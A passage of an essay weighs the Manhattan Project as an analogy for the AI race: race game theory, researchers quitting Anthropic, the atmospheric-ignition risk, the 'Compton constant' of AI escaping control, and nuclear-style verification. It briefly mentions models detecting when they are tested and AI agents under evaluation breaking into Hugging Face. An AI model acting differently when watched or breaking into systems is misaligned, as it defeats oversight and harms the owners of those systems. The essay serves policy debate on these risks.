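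The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, each country must be more than 50% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could choose to race despite knowing the risk. If it thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, but that abstaining carries a 20% risk that China builds it with equally bad results, it will build.

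*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Supporters of racing reply that China will not stop, so an American offer to hold back would only hand it the lead. They have a point, which the model's assumptions partly exclude. Chinese leaders might believe in the military advantage but doubt that anyone will lose control of the system, and winning alone would then look much better to them than the payoff of 2 it has in the model. But the risk of war does not depend on what they believe about control. A government that expects superintelligence to bring total dominance must also expect its rivals to act against it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

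The history of the bomb fits only part of the trap. While the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union spied and caught up but did not attack. But the Soviet Union had little means of striking American laboratories, and a few atomic bombs did not threaten to make Soviet forces permanently useless. Restraint would also require each side to check that the other was keeping its word, which may be harder with AI than with bomb-making.

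### Four ways to behave at Los Alamos

Individuals also had choices to make, whatever their governments did. In August 2023 Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had worked both on AI and at Los Alamos, was invited to speak before a private screening of *Oppenheimer* for an audience that included many AI workers. In the published version of his remarks, *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he recalls meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why, in that case, they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

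Nielsen then offered his audience four models from the Manhattan Project, which he called caricatures. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks both risked their lives trying to do right and made a terrible mistake. He takes this as a warning that courage and moral seriousness are not enough. Robert Wilson joined out of a considered fear of Germany, thought half-heartedly about leaving when Germany surrendered, and stayed. After the Trinity test he told an exuberant Richard Feynman, whom he had recruited, "It's a terrible thing that we made." Oppenheimer feared the Nazis too, but Nielsen also sees ambition in him, and sees self-justification in Oppenheimer's later talk of technically sweet problems.

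Rotblat, the fourth, asked to leave at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Security officers falsely accused him of dealings with Soviet agents and pressed him to keep his reasons for leaving to himself. He didn't expect his departure to affect the project, and it didn't. But he went on to help found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev and Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, credited the conferences with reducing the nuclear threat, and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

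Nielsen says this refutes the familiar excuse that taking part is all right because one person's refusal changes nothing. It does refute the excuse as a general rule, since a refusal can have effects years later that nobody could have predicted. But it doesn't show that quitting usually works. People remember Rotblat for what he did afterwards, and nobody would mention in a talk a physicist who quit and then taught quietly for forty years. Physicists could also work on arms control later without having quit. Hans Bethe stayed until the end and later pressed for a ban on nuclear tests, and Szilard, who also stayed, took part in Pugwash. Rotblat's resignation may have given him more moral authority, but it is hard to say how much of what he later achieved came from it.

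Those who stayed and tried to change the outcome did no better, at least in 1945. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race, because secrecy could not keep other countries from building their own bombs. A panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms and had refused them. It did not reach him before Hiroshima. The scientists had more success the following year, when their public lobbying helped put atomic energy under civilian control.

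In the comments on his essay, Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project scientists had given up their strongest leverage, the threat to leave. In 1949, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Bethe and James Conant, a chemist who advised the government, all opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost the argument and kept working with the programme. Ellsberg knew of only one person who quit over the hydrogen bomb, his father, who designed factories.

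### Leaving Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of work on training models there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic had but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

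He had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), so it was hard to accuse him of advertising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed there, backed his account of what people at the company believe. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and admitting that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence.

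Unlike Rotblat, Coxon could say why he was leaving. His post drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers began to call for regulation. But he was also in a harder position than Rotblat, who left because he had found out that there was no race. Other companies plainly are building these systems, so someone who quits has to consider who will do the work instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had made that argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He says many AI companies don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore rejects the idea that they all wish they could slow down and are waiting for one another. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow a little and those who stayed would be less careful. He also argues that a company at the frontier can invent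 cheap safety measures for others to copy and show regulators what is practical. Karnofsky has a large stake in Anthropic's success because his wife is a founder and its president, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, took the other side on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, and says he too once believed whatever let him carry on with work he loved. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that no company or country is ready to build such systems safely. He compares the moment with 1946, when the United States brought its plan for international control to the United Nations and the plan failed because of a race that "neither side would step out of first". He also has an interest,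 since he runs a non-profit laboratory and is asking people to join it.

Bengio's letter contains some evidence against Karnofsky. Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all addressed the UN Security Council the week before, and he says the two executives' speeches were very like his own call to slow down. If they meant what they said, the heads of two leading companies do want a way out, and the problem is one of coordination after all. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law, as Joe Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton left shortly before Coxon to join METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, a middle course between staying at Anthropic and keeping silent. Scientists have also gone back to petitions. In October, 400 of them, including Bengio and Hinton, signed an open letter calling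 for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

Staying may also feed the race. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, wrote to former colleagues on 1 December that the company is determined to stay ahead because it believes only it can be trusted. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports Zarkesh's view that this has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. Each company can reason the same way about the others, as each country can. Nate Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, is less sure that building is always wrong in these circumstances. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on the job because others would do it worse has an even greater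 duty to change the circumstances.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 although he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks the company does more good than harm and that he can help shape its models' character. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Wilson's regret suggests that people absorbed in the work can easily miss such a moment, and that those who stay would be wise to decide in advance what would make them leave. Anthropic once made such a commitment, pledging to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. It has since removed the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026).

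## How well does the atomic bomb fit as a comparison for AI?

Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said he would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance that it would destroy the earth had been more than about three in a million. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies to calculate their own odds, as he believes Compton did. It isn't clear that they can, because they may lack the kind of theory that physicists used to work out what to calculate when they worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

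### Could the air burn?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, roughly four million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns. If enough of that energy heated the nitrogen nearby, more nuclei would fuse and the reaction would spread. Oppenheimer travelled by train to Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan to discuss the problem. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

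Bethe approached the problem with a calculation. Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very hard. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller argument in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, but the air loses energy when electrons swerve past nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape through the cooler air around them. Fusion can spread only if it supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. They calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and found that the losses were larger at every temperature they considered.

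They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". A value below 1 would have meant that the air could burn. The factor shrank as the temperature rose. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report as putting the factor's lowest value at about 1.6, which the physicists found "disquieting". But they had deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very readily, and only bombs far bigger than any then planned could produce temperatures that high. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy to light through an effect that Compton had discovered in the 1920s.

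By 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not have called ignition strictly impossible. Bethe had another reason for confidence. In an explanation that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, he pointed out that the material around an atomic bomb stays much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be rarer there than in stars. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used an accelerator that the government had built for the purpose to measure nitrogen fusion. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

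### Where "three in a million" comes from

None of this work produced a probability. The famous figure, which was primarily a limit on the risk Compton would accept, comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the test, based on an interview with him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as saying that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation put it slightly lower.

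Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin* in 1975 as evidence that the danger had been real. Bethe replied, with some irritation, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He could draw on decades of measurements and bomb tests that Compton did not have in 1942. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have derived that probability from a comparison between energy gained and energy lost. Compton may have chosen a limit that felt small enough and then found from the physics that the risk was well below it.

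Later writers have reported the number inconsistently. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Tegmark's own paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark wrote that paper with three of his students, and it defines the Compton constant as the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. He told the Guardian that his calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is 300,000 times Compton's limit as Buck reported it, and 30,000 times the limit as Tegmark's paper states it. Both gaps are so wide that the confusion over the original figure hardly matters. Hubinger's and Carlsmith's 10% would also be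 more than 30,000 times Buck's figure.

The paper examines a plan in which people use an AI they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Tegmark and his students model each step as a contest between a weaker and a stronger player, and use games between AI models, such as debates, to estimate how often the weaker one wins. They add that the number of times a developer has to run the risk also matters. If each round of supervision had a 1% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, people would have about a 37% chance of still being in control after 100 rounds.

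This is a real attempt at measurement, but it can't support a number the way physics did. The laws of fusion and radiation are the same in a bomb as in a star, so the physicists could make every assumption too pessimistic and check whether the air still would not burn. Nobody knows of a similar law in AI that guarantees some process will always offset the danger. A win rate in a debate game may be a poor guide to how a superintelligence with its own aims would behave, especially since AI models can sometimes detect when someone is testing them.

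Developers can make an argument rather like Bethe's for weak systems, which could not do catastrophic damage even if they tried. But that argument fails for a superintelligence. Even with good theory, the physicists sometimes made mistakes. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and later found that this was very difficult.

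Tegmark answers that companies have to do better than "we feel good about it", and that if several of them calculated the Compton constant and agreed, governments would find the political will to act. A company would at least have to show its assumptions, which outsiders could challenge, but it would also have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that gave a low number. Compton's limit seems easier to apply to AI than his supposed calculation. A company can say in advance what chance of disaster would make it stop, even without a theory of superintelligence, and critics could then ask why its limit was so much higher than Compton's three in a million.

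### What AI is for, and who gets it

An atomic bomb has one use, and the governments that own bombs keep them. AI models write software, help with homework and sort through military intelligence, and their makers sell access to the public. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think such differences outweigh the similarities. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so inspectors can look for those materials. They can't separate peaceful from dangerous uses of AI this way, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* likewise objects that AI is a general-purpose technology.

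In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks that writers have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She finds command partly similar in the two cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements make people uneasy, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

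But missiles kill within half an hour of an order, while a released model does damage later, when people misuse it. Gibbons quotes *The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the nuclear policy experts Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who say the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares the danger to nuclear winter, the slow, indirect effect of a nuclear war on the climate. It warns that treating AI like a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

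That objection fits some kinds of release better than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't get them back, just as nobody can recall a missile in flight.

Nuclear safety measures are harder to apply to AI. During the Cold War, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working without a code. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that rivals would be glad to see each other use. But while everyone agrees on what it means for a bomb to go off, a lock on an AI model would have to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Klyman and Piliero also note that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little further training.

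Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Official calls for a new Manhattan Project instead imply speeding up, since the original was a crash programme that spent heavily to save time.

### A project with shareholders

The Manhattan Project belonged to the government. Private companies did much of the building, but on the government's terms. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. AI companies decide for themselves what to build, which made Torenberg's example of an imagined bomb company effective. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) predicts that governments will get access to AI's capabilities without controlling the timeline or priorities of its development.

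The economic historian Adam Tooze considers this the decisive difference. In a *Financial Times* column that he discusses in his newsletter (Tooze, 2026, *Against historic normalization*), he writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" are driving AI, rather than "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

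He is right that stopping AI would cost investors a great deal, and that they will fight it. But the Manhattan Project had no investors, and it continued even after Germany surrendered. A government that owns a project can have its own reasons to finish it, so public ownership doesn't make anyone more likely to choose to stop. It does make stopping easier, because a government can halt its own project with an order, whereas it needs a law to halt work at private companies, and they can lobby against one.

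### Seeing it and stopping it

Nolan has raised doubts about the comparison. He said in 2023 that countries can spot a bomb programme because it requires an enormous industrial effort, and he did not think this applied to AI. His view no longer fits how companies build the most capable models. The largest new data centres use a gigawatt or more of electricity, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and satellites can photograph the building sites. The chips are also a bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero compare them to enriched uranium, and reported that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power.

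Nolan's objection does hold for trained models. A country that steals the design of a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hard to move unnoticed. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the finished product, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. So inspectors might catch a government training a new model in secret, but could do little about copies of an old one. A photograph of a data centre also doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

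In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) say that people who propose inspections for AI often treat two nuclear precedents as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian programme does not divert material to weapons. Arms control treaties let rival states check on each other, by sending inspectors or by monitoring from a distance, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests. An AI agreement would probably need both kinds of checks. Panda and McKeon think political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI.

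Attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control failed after the war. Under the American plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Among them, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. When Oppenheimer was asked in 1965 about talks with the Soviets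 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they should have happened "the day after Trinity" (Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*).

The talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026 were far more modest than the plan of 1946. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported. In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). These steps look more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them. The United States and China had also publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, as an interview in War on the Rocks notes,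 although that limits only one use of AI.

China has less reason than the Soviet Union had to suspect that an agreement would freeze it in second place, because the United States has no monopoly on advanced AI. Hatz reports an argument that the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in restraint. If that is right, rough equality between the United States and China could help them reach an agreement, but only if both governments come to fear AI more than falling behind.

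Some strategists oppose any such agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that countries have harder and more urgent work to do at home before they aim for international frameworks. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes American precedents for regulation, such as stockbroking and the electricity grid, where an industry body supervises companies and answers to a government agency.

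Nuclear inspectors also never had to deal with weapons that pursued their own aims. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting warheads and guarding launch codes protects against people, but AI inspectors might also have to deal with a system that works around them. In this respect atmospheric ignition is a closer match than the bomb, since the physicists feared a reaction in the air's nitrogen that would continue without human control, though it could not have tried to deceive them.

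### What the defenders keep

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She argues that researchers use it for purposes that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. It gives them terms for describing how rivals threaten and reassure each other, and it lends credibility to ambitious proposals because governments once took similar ones seriously. Even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the closest precedent for AI may be the early Cold War as a whole, when several powerful technologies arrived together.

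This defence is reasonable, but if the comparison is useful both where it fits and where it doesn't, its usefulness is not evidence that AI resembles the bomb. Klyman and Piliero want policymakers to study aviation, biosecurity and outer space as well. Tooze worries instead that people find historical comparisons comforting because they already know how the story ended. The Cold War did not end in nuclear war, and people could easily take too much reassurance from that.

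The comparison with the scientists' conduct after the war depends less on whether the technologies are alike. In November 1945, people who had built the bomb founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the group's founding belief that technically trained people have an ethical obligation to take responsibility for how others use their work. Scientists also did practical work, as in 1958, when experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, five years before their governments signed a treaty limiting them. Panda and McKeon want AI researchers to prepare in the same way while an agreement still looks unlikely.

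Scientists who warn the public can also gain from doing so. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on the scientific myths of the nuclear age, argues that any dispute between experts about AI is also a contest for money and influence. It suggests that some well-funded people who predict catastrophe may want the kind of job security that the Cold War gave to weapons experts. It concedes that its own side, independent scientists who call for outside evaluation of AI, is making a financial argument as well.
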